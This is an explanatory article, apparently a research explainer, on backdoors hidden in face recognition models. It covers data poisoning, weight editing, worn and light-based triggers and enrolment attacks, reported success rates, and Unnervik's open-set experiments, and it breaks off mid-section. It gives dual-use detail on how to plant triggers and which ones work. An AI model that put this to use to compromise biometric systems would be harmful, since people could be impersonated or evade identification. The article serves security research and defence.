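# Detecting hidden backdoors in face and biometric recognition models

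## What is a backdoor in a face recognition model?

A face recognition model is a neural network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, so that a computer can judge whether two pictures show the same person. Phones and laptops use these models to unlock for their owners, and airports use them at automated border gates. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into the model and that appears only when the picture contains a trigger, which is a pattern, object or facial feature the attacker has chosen. The model recognises people about as well as a clean model does until the trigger appears, when it mistakes one person for another, and somebody could then pass through a border gate on another person's passport. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations of backdoors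 in neural networks to 2017, and face recognition has been a frequent test case since.

### From a photograph to a match

The recognition model is one component of a longer chain. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of whole face recognition systems, describes the usual order. First, a detector network finds the face in the camera image and marks landmarks such as the eyes. An alignment step then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes always sit in the same place. Next, an anti-spoofing network checks that a live person, not a photo or a screen, is in front of the camera. If the face passes, the feature extractor computes the embedding. In the paper's experiments, this is a list of 512 numbers computed from a face image of 112 by 112 pixels. When a user enrols, the system stores the embedding in a database. When the user returns, it computes a new embedding and compares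 it with the stored one.

It helps to picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. Training moves the arrows for photos of the same person close together and pushes the arrows for different people apart. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The upper part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The lower part divides out the lengths of the arrows, so only their directions count. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Some systems use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity and runs from 0 to 2. Someone has to choose a threshold for either measure. A system that uses distance declares a match if the distance between two embeddings is at or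 below the threshold.

No threshold avoids all mistakes. The system can accept two different people as the same person (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a false non-match). A looser threshold produces more false matches and fewer false non-matches, so neither rate means much without the other. Le Roux and colleagues therefore report their models' false non-match rates at fixed false match rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

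Systems use these comparisons for verification and identification (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*). Verification is a one-to-one comparison to check whether two images show the same person, as when a phone compares a face with its owner's. Identification is a one-to-many search of a database for the person in an image. Both use the same embeddings, so a backdoor in the feature extractor threatens both.

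The difference between closed-set and open-set recognition matters a great deal for detection. In closed-set recognition, the model chooses from a fixed list of K people, all of whom appeared in its training data, by giving each a probability and picking the highest. In open-set recognition, there is no list. The model outputs an embedding, and the people whose embeddings the system compares may never have appeared in training. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) makes the same distinction for voices, treating identification of a known speaker as a closed-set task and verification of an unseen one as an open-set task. Biometric systems are usually open-set, because their makers cannot know in advance who will stand in front of the camera. Most published work on backdoors in face recognition has nevertheless used closed-set models, as *Model Pairing Using Embedding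 Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### Impostor, victim and trigger

Unnervik and colleagues, most of them at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, call the person who presents the trigger the impostor, and the person the model then takes them for the victim. A one-to-one backdoor works for one chosen impostor only. If anybody else puts on the same trigger, the model still recognises them as themselves. An all-to-one backdoor works for anybody who shows the trigger. (The "one-to-one" here has nothing to do with the one-to-one comparison in verification.)

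Their paper illustrates a one-to-one backdoor with photos of two actors. Rowan Atkinson is the victim, Bruce Lee is the impostor, and the trigger is a checkerboard pattern. The system accepts two images as the same person if their embeddings are less than 0.25 apart. These are the distances:

| | Atkinson | Lee | Lee with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from a photo of Atkinson** | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
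| **Distance from a photo of Lee** | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

In the first two columns, the model works as it should. Two photos of Atkinson are 0.12 apart, which is a match, while Atkinson and Lee are 1.32 apart, which is clearly not. In the last column, Lee has the checkerboard on his face. His embedding is then 0.19 from Atkinson's, so the system accepts him as Atkinson. It is also 0.87 from the embedding of his own ordinary photo, so the system would no longer accept him as Lee. In a clean model, the checkerboard would make little difference, and the last column would look much like the one before it.

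Anyone who tests this model with ordinary photos will see only the first two columns. Even a tester who guessed the trigger would have to put it on the right person to find the backdoor. A stricter threshold would not help much. To keep Lee out, the operator would have to set it below 0.19, not far above the distance of 0.12 between two ordinary photos of Atkinson. The system would then start to reject genuine users in bad light or at an odd angle.

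For a digital trigger, Unnervik and colleagues write the altered image x′ as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern, m is a mask of the same size as the image, and ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original image stays where the mask is 0, the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1, and values in between blend the two. Some triggers do not fit this formula. In his doctoral thesis, *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) mentions face filters that add a smile or make a person look older. The changes such a filter makes depend on the face, so two triggered images may share no patch of pixels.

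### Measuring whether a backdoor works

Guo and colleagues set two conditions for an effective backdoor. The model has to perform about as well as a clean one on ordinary images, or its user would notice, and the trigger has to work with high probability. The attack success rate measures the second condition. It is the share of triggered impostor images that the model takes for the victim.

A backdoor can be flawed even when both of these figures are high. Unnervik and colleagues saw networks with high accuracy and a high attack success rate that could no longer recognise the victim, or the impostor without the trigger. Their training data contained more than 10,000 people, so a failure on one person barely changes the average accuracy. They therefore measure accuracy on the impostor and the victim separately, and typically count a backdoor as successful only if all four figures reach 80%.

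The meaning of an attack success rate depends on the attack. In the open-set, all-to-one attack that Le Roux and colleagues study, an accomplice enrols in the system while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the accomplice's stored embedding. Their success rate is the share of pairs of different people, both wearing the trigger, that the system accepts as one person. It came close to 100% for some of their models, but this does not mean that a stranger could pass as an honest user who had enrolled without a trigger. They also tried to build a trigger that would match many honest users at once, but that attack's success rate never exceeded 15.2%.

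### Printed photos, masks and adversarial examples

People can fool face recognition without any backdoor. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds up a printed photo of the victim, plays a video or wears a mask. The model is intact and works as intended, but the face it recognises is a fake. An adversarial example is a pattern that an attacker computes to make an untampered model fail. Researchers have printed such patterns on glasses frames that let the wearer pass as somebody else.

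A backdoor attack starts earlier than an adversarial one, because the attacker has to alter the model, or what goes into it, before anybody uses it. Kilany and Mahfouz similarly distinguish evasion attacks, which manipulate the input of a finished model, from poisoning attacks, which corrupt what the model learns. The extra effort lets the attacker choose the trigger freely, instead of having to accept whatever odd-looking pattern the computation produces for an adversarial example. The trigger can be something ordinary that bears no resemblance to the victim. Unnervik lists a headband, a tattoo and a pair of arbitrary glasses among the triggers that have worked on real faces in front of real cameras.

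This is also why anti-spoofing checks may let a trigger through. These checks look for signs that the camera is seeing a print, a screen or a mask. An impostor using a backdoor is a live person showing their own face, and if the trigger is a moustache or a pair of reading glasses, the check has nothing fake to find. Unnervik and colleagues infer this from the purpose of the checks and did not measure it. Le Roux and colleagues measured how often triggered images got past an anti-spoofing network, though with more conspicuous triggers. With patches, such as a small square of random pixels, only about 20% of the images reached the feature extractor. With a faint wave pattern across the whole face, 79.4% did in one of their systems. So an anti-spoofing check can stop a good share of crude triggers, even though it wasn't designed to. These results don't measure how well it would work against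 ordinary glasses, and an attacker might also put a backdoor into the anti-spoofing network itself.

### How a compromised model reaches its user

Since the attacker has to get at the model before the user does, security researchers class backdoors as supply-chain attacks. Unnervik and colleagues list four openings:

- The developer trains on a dataset that a third party provided or contributed to.
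- The developer uses a third party's computers for the training.
- The user takes a pretrained model from a third party.
- A malicious insider works in the team that collects the data or trains the model.

How much an attacker can change depends on their access to the model. Guo and colleagues call it partial control when the attacker influences only part of the training, for instance by adding altered images to the dataset (data poisoning). Under full control, the attacker trains the model and can change the data, the labels and the training procedure. Some attackers may also edit the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, after training.

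Unnervik describes how an ordinary project can end up with a backdoored model without anybody being careless. One institution collects face images from the web, labels them automatically and publishes the dataset. A second downloads the dataset, trains a model on it and publishes the model. A third downloads the model, runs some performance tests and deploys it. The third institution cannot see what happened at the other two, and its tests use ordinary photos. Unnervik bases his threat model (his assumptions about what the attacker can do) on the third institution's position. The user had no part in making the model, and the attacker may have used any of the methods above. This is the hardest case for a detector because the defender can assume so little about the backdoor.

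Users often train a downloaded model a little further on their own data. In two recent laboratory studies, neither of them on faces, this kind of training nearly removed one backdoor and activated another. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) reports on researchers at Imperial College London who tampered with speech-to-text models so that one chosen person's voice triggered output the attacker had picked. When they retrained the tampered Whisper model on clean audio, the backdoor almost disappeared. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor for image models that the user's own customisation switches on. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before customisation, the same as in a clean model, and on close to 99% afterwards. A user who checked the model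 on arrival would have found nothing, and most of the poisoned models passed the published defences that the researchers ran on them.

### Has anybody found one in use?

A limited search of the web and the news in October 2026 found no confirmed backdoor in a deployed biometric system. In 2024, Unnervik knew of no case outside the laboratory in which someone had used a backdoor hidden in the weights of any model, biometric or not.

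He contrasts this with malicious code in shared models, which does have documented cases. A security firm found around a hundred models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, that carried code that runs on the user's computer when they load the model. Researchers may have uploaded some of these as experiments. Investigators can take such code apart and read it, and Hugging Face offers an optional file format, Safetensors, that can't store such code. A backdoor in the weights consists of millions of numbers that look much like those in any other model, with no extra code.

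The trade press gives a similar picture. ID Tech Wire's *OneFlip Attack Shows How a Single Bit Flip Can Backdoor AI* covers a research attack that plants a backdoor by changing a single bit of a model, with success rates above 99% and an accuracy loss of about 0.1%. The article describes effects on face recognition systems only as a possibility. The industry today is focused on a different kind of attack. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts* is mainly about deepfakes that fraudsters feed into identity checks.

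Researchers have demonstrated backdoors in face recognition many times in the laboratory, but nobody has yet publicly confirmed one in the field. The absence of confirmed cases is fairly weak evidence that there are none. Unnervik and colleagues note that without thorough detection methods, we can only speculate about whether such attacks have happened. A working backdoor also leaves very little trace, since the system would log an ordinary match. On the other hand, a fraudster with a good deepfake doesn't need access to training data, and it is plausible that most attackers prefer this easier method.

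### When a detector works and what it can see

Offline detection examines a model before deployment to decide whether it is fit for use. The attacker plays no part at this stage, so the tester has to find traces of a trigger they have never seen. Run-time detection checks each input while the model is in use. An impostor must present the trigger to use the backdoor, which gives the detector a chance to catch them. But run-time detection has to continue for as long as the model is in use, and it can never certify a model as clean, as Unnervik points out, since a year without alarms may only mean that nobody has used the backdoor yet.

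The other difference is the defender's access to the model. With white-box access, the defender can read the model's weights and internal values. With black-box access, the defender sees only its outputs, which for an open-set model are the embeddings. A company that rents face recognition as an online service typically has black-box access, which rules out a large part of the available methods. Eight of the eleven that Unnervik compares require white-box access. Papers on attacks use the same terms to describe the attacker instead. Kilany and Mahfouz, for example, call an attack white-box when the attacker has full information about the model.

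A detector's errors need different names from those of the recognition system. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless images or clean models that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share of backdoor activations or backdoored models that it fails to flag. Unnervik and colleagues call these the false non-match rate and the false match rate, because they count an image as a "match" when their detector finds no backdoor in it. The false alarm rate matters particularly at run time. At a border gate with 10,000 travellers a day, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would stop about 100 honest people every day, while an impostor with a trigger might come once a year or never.

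## How does an attacker plant a trigger in a biometric model?

The most common method is data poisoning. The attacker secretly adds altered photos to the training data, and the model learns the backdoor when the developer trains it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the danger of paying someone else to train a network. The service can return a model that performs very well on the customer's test images and fails only on images the attacker has chosen. Other attackers retrain a finished model or edit its weights, and some recent attacks don't change the model at all.

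### Poisoning the training data

Suppose again that Bruce Lee is the impostor, Rowan Atkinson is the victim and the trigger is a checkerboard. Unnervik describes the usual procedure:

1. The attacker copies the photos of Lee in the training set.
2. They add the checkerboard to the copies.
3. They change the label on the copies from "Lee" to "Atkinson".
4. They mix the copies with the original dataset, and the model trains on the mixture.

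The original photos of both men stay in the dataset under their correct names.

The second step uses the formula from the previous section, x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, in which the mask m determines how much of the pattern p shows at each pixel. Here is the calculation for four pixels of a grey photo, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), with a black and white pattern:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
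|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original photo (x)** | 120 | 130 | 90 | 200 |
| **Pattern (p)** | 255 | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| **Pasted trigger (m = 0, 0, 1, 1)** | 120 | 130 | 255 | 0 |
| **Blended trigger (m = 0.2 everywhere)** | 147 | 104 | 123 | 160 |

The pasted trigger leaves the first two pixels alone and replaces the other two completely. The blended trigger changes every pixel a little, so the first pixel becomes 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 255 = 147. A pasted trigger looks like a sticker on the photo, while a blended one looks like a faint reflection across it.

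In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested two methods, blending a Hello Kitty picture into whole face images and pasting glasses onto faces. They also combined the two methods by adding purple sunglasses to the training photos at only 20% strength, which made them hard to see. The trained model still responded to the same sunglasses at full strength. With 57 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Five images were enough when the trigger was a single photo of a face instead of a pattern that works on many faces. The attacker in this scenario doesn't know the model or the rest of the training data, so one dishonest member of a data collection team could carry out the attack.

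All 57 poisoned images, out of 600,000 in the dataset, carry the victim's name. The dataset had 1,283 people, with about 470 images per person on average, so roughly a tenth of the images under the victim's name would be poisoned. This is why Guo and colleagues define one poisoning ratio for the whole dataset and another for a single class. Fading the sunglasses hides the trigger, but the images still show the wrong person. A developer who looked carefully through the victim's folder could discover the attack, but would have to know which of the 1,283 folders to check.

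Guo and colleagues call this a corrupted-label attack, because the attacker chooses the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can add images but the developer labels them. The poisoned images might be genuine photos of the victim with the trigger added, correctly labelled with the victim's name, so checking names against faces would not reveal the poisoning. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), which proposes a defence for face recognition, focuses on clean-label attacks.

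### Why the model learns both the rule and the exception

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Guo and colleagues split the total loss of a poisoned model into two sums:

total loss = Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ L(f(x̃ⱼ), ỹⱼ)

The first sum runs over the ordinary images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and the second runs over the poisoned images x̃ⱼ with labels ỹⱼ. Here f is the model's output for an image, and L is the loss on that image. The developer doesn't know that there are two sums and reduces the total by running the same procedure as for a clean model.

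A photo of Lee and its poisoned copy are identical except for the checkerboard, but the original is labeled "Lee" and the copy is labeled "Atkinson". A model can match both labels only by treating the checkerboard as evidence for Atkinson. A face recognition network has millions of weights, so it can usually learn this exception without getting noticeably worse at everything else.

For an all-to-one backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to photos of many different people and labels all the photos with the victim's name. The trigger is then the only obvious thing these photos have in common.

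A developer who watches the training is unlikely to notice the poisoning. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) trained models with and without poisoned photos, and the loss on ordinary photos fell in much the same way. Unnervik notes that poisoning may require changes to the loss function or other training settings to balance ordinary accuracy against the attack success rate. An attacker with full control of the training can make those changes, but one who only contributes photos can't.

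### Fitting a trigger to a finished model

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu and colleagues start with a model that someone else has trained and have no access to its training data. According to Unnervik, the attacker first works backwards from the model's outputs to reconstruct a stand-in image for each person it can recognise. The attacker then selects a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, and searches for a pattern that makes it respond as strongly as possible. Finally, the attacker retrains the model on the reconstructed images, half of which carry the pattern and are labelled as the victim.

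This attack starts with a pattern that already has a strong effect inside the model, and retraining then connects that effect to the victim. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker picks any pattern, and training then makes the model respond to it.

In a trojaning attack, the attacker can choose the trigger's shape, but a search determines the pattern inside it, and the result often looks suspicious. Unnervik suspects that such patterns would be hard to reproduce in front of a real camera. The method also requires a closed-set model, because the reconstruction depends on a fixed list of people. In Unnervik's comparison of published attacks, trojaning has an attack success rate above 90%, but accuracy on ordinary images is only 55–78%. Still, the method shows that a model can contain a backdoor even if its training set is clean.

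### Editing the weights directly

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) also avoid retraining by changing the weights in the last layer of an open-set model with a single calculation. The backdoor responds to any ordinary photo of the people the attacker has selected, so their faces serve as the trigger and the attacker doesn't have to add one.

Suppose a model's embeddings have three numbers instead of 512, and photos of Anna give (1, 0, 0), photos of Ben give (0, 1, 0) and photos of Carla give (0, 0, 1). These embeddings are all at right angles, so the system treats them as different people. The attacker then flattens the space along the line that connects Anna's embedding to Ben's. This moves both embeddings to (½, ½, 0) and raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 1, while Carla's embedding stays the same. The system will now accept Anna as Ben and Ben as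 Anna, whereas a poisoned model typically allows impersonation in only one direction.

A real model handles more people than it has dimensions, so somebody else's arrow will always have a small part along the flattened direction. But in 512 dimensions, two random arrows are almost always nearly perpendicular, so flattening one direction barely changes the angles between other people's arrows.

The same method can make a person unrecognisable to the system. If the attacker flattens the space along the direction of Anna's own arrow, only the small differences between her photos remain. These point in all directions, so the system no longer matches one photo of her with another. Someone on a watch list could use this to pass cameras without being recognised.

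Zehavi and colleagues tested both versions on FaceNet, a widely used face recognition model. After they merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the model classified photos of the two as the same person 98.47% of the time. When they hid ten celebrities one at a time, it failed to match two photos of the same celebrity between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. In most cases, accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.05%. Hiding all ten in the same model reduced the success rate for each by no more than 1.01%, so several attackers could tamper with one model without knowing about each other.

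The attacker needs some photos of the people concerned and must be able to read and change the last layer's weights. They don't need any training data or to know who will be enrolled in the system. Since developers often retrain only the last layer of a public model, an attacker could upload the altered model as an ordinary fine-tuned version. A detector that searches for triggers has no pattern to find. The flattening does leave a mathematical trace in the last layer, but Zehavi and colleagues also describe a variant that hides it.

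### Digital patterns and worn objects

How easily a defender could notice a trigger depends on what it is made of. A digital patch such as the checkerboard is conspicuous in a photo, and Wenger and colleagues point out that the attacker has to add it after the camera has taken the image. That would be difficult at a border gate but easier where a service accepts uploaded pictures. Unnervik gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which asks users to upload a photo of their ID. A faint pattern blended across the whole image is harder to see but also has to be added after the photo is taken, which is why Chen and colleagues also tried glasses.

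Wenger and colleagues carried out the first large test of triggers that people can actually wear. They recruited ten volunteers and photographed them indoors and outdoors with a phone, for a total of 3,205 images. In 535 of these the volunteers wore no trigger, and in the other 2,670 they wore one of seven everyday objects. The researchers then trained three types of network to choose among the ten volunteers, with poisoned photos making up a quarter of the training data. They repeated each attack with every volunteer as the victim. These are the average attack success rates:

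| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dot stickers** | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| **Sunglasses** | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| **Face tattoo, outline** | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| **Face tattoo, filled in** | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| **White tape** | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| **Bandana** | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| **Earrings** | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers, and the only weak result among them was white tape on DenseNet. Clean models recognised 99–100% of ordinary photos. Models backdoored with sunglasses did about as well, but accuracy fell to around 90% in some of those backdoored with stickers or tattoos, a drop that a tester might notice if they had a clean model for comparison. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test images didn't reliably stop the attack. The success rate with the sunglasses and the bandana stayed high even when the distortion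 noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary photos.

The earrings failed because of where people wear them. Size can't be the reason, because tattoos of about the same size worked. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, the rate fell to 81%. The networks relied mostly on the centre of the face and gave little weight to anything at its edge. A defender therefore has good reason to check the face first, although a trigger beside it can still work more than half the time.

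These experiments gave the attacker a lot of power by letting them poison photos of all ten people. A second experiment more closely matched what a dishonest crowdworker could do. The researchers added their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures, poisoned only the volunteers' photos and chose the victims from among the public figures. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape. The attacker also doesn't have to photograph anybody, because models trained on digitally added sunglasses or bandanas responded to the real objects as well.

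This six-year-old study is evidence that worn triggers can work, but weaker evidence of how often they would work at an airport. Its models chose from a list of 10 or 75 people, while a border gate has to compare the faces of people it hasn't seen before. In the main experiment, the attacker needed to poison 15–25% of the training data, compared with about one image in 10,000 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The datasets, networks and triggers all differed, so we can't infer from these figures how much data an attacker would have to poison in a modern system.

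*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for identifying the object that activates a backdoored network, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The right object was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on traffic signs, criticises physical triggers because a sticker on a sign affects every passing car until someone removes it. An impostor at a camera can avoid this problem by taking the sunglasses off once they are through.

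### Expressions, filters and make-up

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) uses changes to the face itself as triggers. Some are face filters, including one that applies make-up, and others are real facial expressions. A guard watching the camera would have no reason to stop someone for smiling or wearing make-up.

In Unnervik's comparison, the filters had an attack success rate above 90%, with poisoned images making up 15–50% of the training data. Real expressions were less reliable, with success rates from 46% to 96% and between 20% and 90% of the images poisoned. An outsider who contributes a few photos couldn't poison that much of a dataset, so this attack is more plausible for somebody who runs the training. Unnervik also considers filter triggers mostly a digital threat, because a filter's exact effect is hard to reproduce on a real face. The make-up result comes from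 software, so it doesn't show that make-up applied by hand would work as well.

A common expression also makes the backdoor easier to notice. If a smile activates an all-to-one backdoor, honest users will activate it too, and the operator may notice that many of them match the same person. A rare combination of features would avoid this but look less ordinary.

### Coloured light and poisoned enrolment

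Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, found a trigger that people in the room can't see. Many cameras record an image line by line, so a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to notice is on for some lines and off for others, which leaves coloured stripes across the photo. The attacker installs such lamps where the victim registers their face, then later stands under similar light and tries to pass as the victim. Somebody who inspects the stored photos could see the stripes.

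The attacker needs to control the lighting on both occasions, but doesn't need access to the training data or weights. In simulations, the attack succeeded up to 88% of the time. With real lamps and phones, it succeeded up to 40% of the time within three attempts. That is well below the rates for worn objects, though the attacker controls much less.

This attack has two versions, and the difference matters for detection. In the first, the operator retrains the model on the registered photos, and the model learns to associate the stripes with the victim. This is a clean-label attack, since the photos do show the victim. In the second, the model doesn't change, so the attack doesn't fit the usual definition of a backdoor. The stripes affect only the victim's stored embedding, which then resembles the embedding of anyone else under the same light.

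Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, exploit the same weakness without special lighting. An insider enrols while wearing the trigger, as in the attack that Le Roux and colleagues studied, but here the trigger is a computed patch that works on a clean model. Chen, Shen and colleagues tested this attack, called FIBA, on six face recognition models, five commercial services and three devices. Its success rate reached 100% in some physical tests, including on devices that check for a live person. The insider needs only the right to register their own face, which every student or employee may have. An attacker might also target the live-person check itself. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) proposes a way to poison the networks that perform this check.

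### What the attacker has to control

These attacks make very different demands on the attacker:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| **Glasses or blended patterns** (Chen and colleagues, 2017) | A few dozen training images and their labels | Knowledge of the model and the other training data |
| **Worn objects** (Wenger and colleagues) | 15–25% of the training images and their labels in the main experiment | Control of the training, access to the weights |
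| **Filters and expressions** (Sarkar and colleagues) | 15–90% of the training images and their labels | An object to wear |
| **Trojaning** (Liu and colleagues) | A finished closed-set model, which they retrain | The original training data |
| **Weight editing** (Zehavi and colleagues) | The last layer's weights, plus some photos of the people concerned | Training data, retraining, an added trigger |
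| **Flickering light** (Li and colleagues) | The lighting at registration and at the later attempt | Access to the training data and the weights |
| **Enrolment with a patch** (Chen and colleagues, 2024) | An insider who registers while wearing the patch | Access to the training data and the weights |

Someone who downloads a model usually can't tell which of these attacks to expect. If they obtain the training data and check every image, they may find the poisoned photos, but they will miss any later change to the weights. If they examine the model, they have a chance of finding any of the first five attacks. They would still miss the enrolment attack and the second version of the light attack, because the model is clean and the problem is in the database of enrolled faces.

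## What changes when a model must recognise people it was not trained on?

Both attack and defence become harder. In closed-set recognition, the attacker only has to make the model pick the wrong name from a list, and the defender can check whether any name on that list is suspiciously easy to make the model output. An open-set model has no such list once deployed, so the attacker has to move the impostor's embedding close enough to the victim's for the system to declare a match. The defender has to find out whether some pattern causes such a move, without knowing who the impostor or the victim is.

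### A list in training, none in use

Developers still use a list of people to train an open-set model. During training, the network has an extra final layer, the classification layer, which stores one arrow (a "centre") for each person in the training data. The network computes an embedding for each photo and measures its angle to every centre. The photo's label determines which centre should be closest. After training, the developer removes the classification layer, and the rest of the network outputs embeddings.

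With an ordinary classification loss, the right centre only has to be closer than the others. Unnervik explains that this leaves little space between the embeddings of different people, so the system is more likely to confuse them. Developers of face recognition models therefore use margin losses, which force a gap between people. A common one is ArcFace:

loss = −log [ A / (A + Σ exp(s · cos θⱼ)) ], with A = exp(s · cos(θ + m))

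Here θ is the angle between the photo's embedding and the right person's centre, each θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and another person's centre, m is the margin, and s is a fixed number that enlarges the differences between the scores. The loss is small when A is much larger than the sum next to it.

Suppose the embedding of a Bruce Lee photo lies 40° from Lee's centre and 60° from Rowan Atkinson's. Without a margin, the scores are cos 40° = 0.77 for Lee and cos 60° = 0.50 for Atkinson, so the model already has the right answer. With a margin of 30°, the loss treats the embedding as 70° from Lee's centre. Lee's score drops to cos 70° = 0.34, below Atkinson's, so training has to keep moving the embedding towards Lee's centre. If Atkinson's centre stays 60° away, the embedding ends up within 30° of Lee's. In the version Unnervik describes, a person can have several centres, and the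 loss uses the closest one.

### From a label to a position

An attacker can poison this training in the usual way, by adding photos of Lee with a checkerboard and labelling them "Atkinson". Training then pulls the embeddings of these photos towards Atkinson's centre. But the deployed system no longer has that centre. It compares Lee's new embedding with the one it stored when Atkinson enrolled, which may have been years after training and with a photo the attacker has never seen.

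An attack must pass a stricter test in an open-set system than in a closed-set one. Suppose Lee's triggered photo lies 50° from Atkinson's centre and at least 70° from everyone else's. A closed-set model would label the photo as Atkinson, because his centre is the closest, and the attack would succeed. An open-set system that accepts distances of up to 0.25, as in the earlier example, would reject Lee. If Atkinson's enrolment photo lies exactly at his centre, the distance is 1 − cos 50° = 0.36. Lee's embedding would have to be within about 41° of Atkinson's to be accepted.

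The margin can help and hinder the attacker. If the model learns the backdoor well, the loss pulls the triggered photos tightly around the victim's centre, which is where the attacker wants them. But it also keeps the impostor and the victim far apart, so a small change to the picture has to cause a large jump in the embedding. Unnervik and colleagues say this is why small triggers are so hard to train. In Unnervik's experience, open-set models also train much more slowly than closed-set models and need more adjustment.

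### 240 attempts at a backdoor

In his thesis, Unnervik measured how often poisoning works on a model trained with ArcFace. He used the FaceNet network and CASIA-WebFace, a public dataset with almost 500,000 photos of 10,575 celebrities. He chose 16 of the celebrities, eight men and eight women, and trained one model for every pair of impostor and victim, for a total of 16 × 15 = 240 models. The trigger was a checkerboard on the cheek. He trained on 70% of the photos and tested on the rest.

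A model counted as successfully backdoored only if it reached 80% on all four measures introduced earlier. Adding up his results for the 16 people gives 94 successes, or 39%. By comparison, Raj and colleagues attacked a closed-set model with a dataset of 1,595 people and report an average attack success rate of 99.19%, with 98.34% accuracy on ordinary photos. They used a different network and didn't measure accuracy on the impostor and the victim separately, so the open-set training probably explains only part of this gap.

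The result depended heavily on who the victim and impostor were. Brandy Norwood, Regina King and Tia Carrere each worked as victims in 11 of 15 models, while Jonathan Tucker and Preity Zinta never did. Tucker was also the least successful impostor, with one success in 15.

Unnervik found that the success rate varied most clearly with the number of photos per person. It was highest for people with around 100 photos and lower for people with fewer or more, for impostors and victims alike. With few photos, the model doesn't learn to tell the person apart from everyone else. The decline for people with many photos is harder to explain, but Unnervik suspects that it comes from pairing them with people who have few.

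This could also explain a difference in his results by ethnicity. When the impostor and the victim were both Black, 11 of 12 attacks succeeded, but when a Black impostor was paired with an Indian victim, only 2 of 16 did. The four Black celebrities had between 134 and 492 photos each, compared with an average of about 50 in the dataset, so when two of them were paired, both had many photos. Because the number of photos varied with ethnicity, these figures can't show that ethnicity itself matters. Unnervik also had to assign ethnicity and gender by eye, and he trained each pair only once, so some of the differences may be chance.

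He tried four triggers in a smaller experiment:

| Trigger | Size | Models trained | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flower tattoo** | Medium | 7 | 7 |
| **Checkerboard** | Medium | 5 | 3 |
| **Black and white square** | Small | 5 | 1 |
| **Eyebrow** | Small | 3 | 0 |

The larger triggers worked better, probably because a small patch gives the network less to respond to. Unnervik explains the flower result by suggesting that the network can detect the flower's shapes and colours with the same filters it uses for faces, but must develop a separate one for a checkerboard. With three to seven models per trigger, the difference between large and small triggers is fairly convincing, but the one between the flower and the checkerboard could easily be luck.

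The size effect appeared again when Unnervik and colleagues trained more models with randomly chosen pairs. The attack success rate averaged 98.74% for a large checkerboard and 39.35% for a small square, and the square's results varied greatly between models. Twenty-three models with the checkerboard and six with the square passed all four measures.

The checkerboard average is surprisingly high, given that most of the 240 models failed with the same kind of trigger, network, dataset and loss. But the pairs were different, and the researchers trained for up to five times as long in difficult cases. The 39% may therefore reflect the choice of people and the training settings as much as any general resistance of open-set models.

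An attacker who trains the model can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one working backdoor about 92% of the time, and the attacker would deliver only that model. This estimate is too high for an attacker who needs a particular victim, because attacks on some victims never succeeded. Someone who only contributes photos to a dataset gets one attempt and can't check the result before the developer releases the model.

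### When the model forgets a person

Many of the failed models would have looked like successes if Unnervik had measured only overall accuracy and the attack success rate. Here is an invented example with 10,575 people who have equally many photos:

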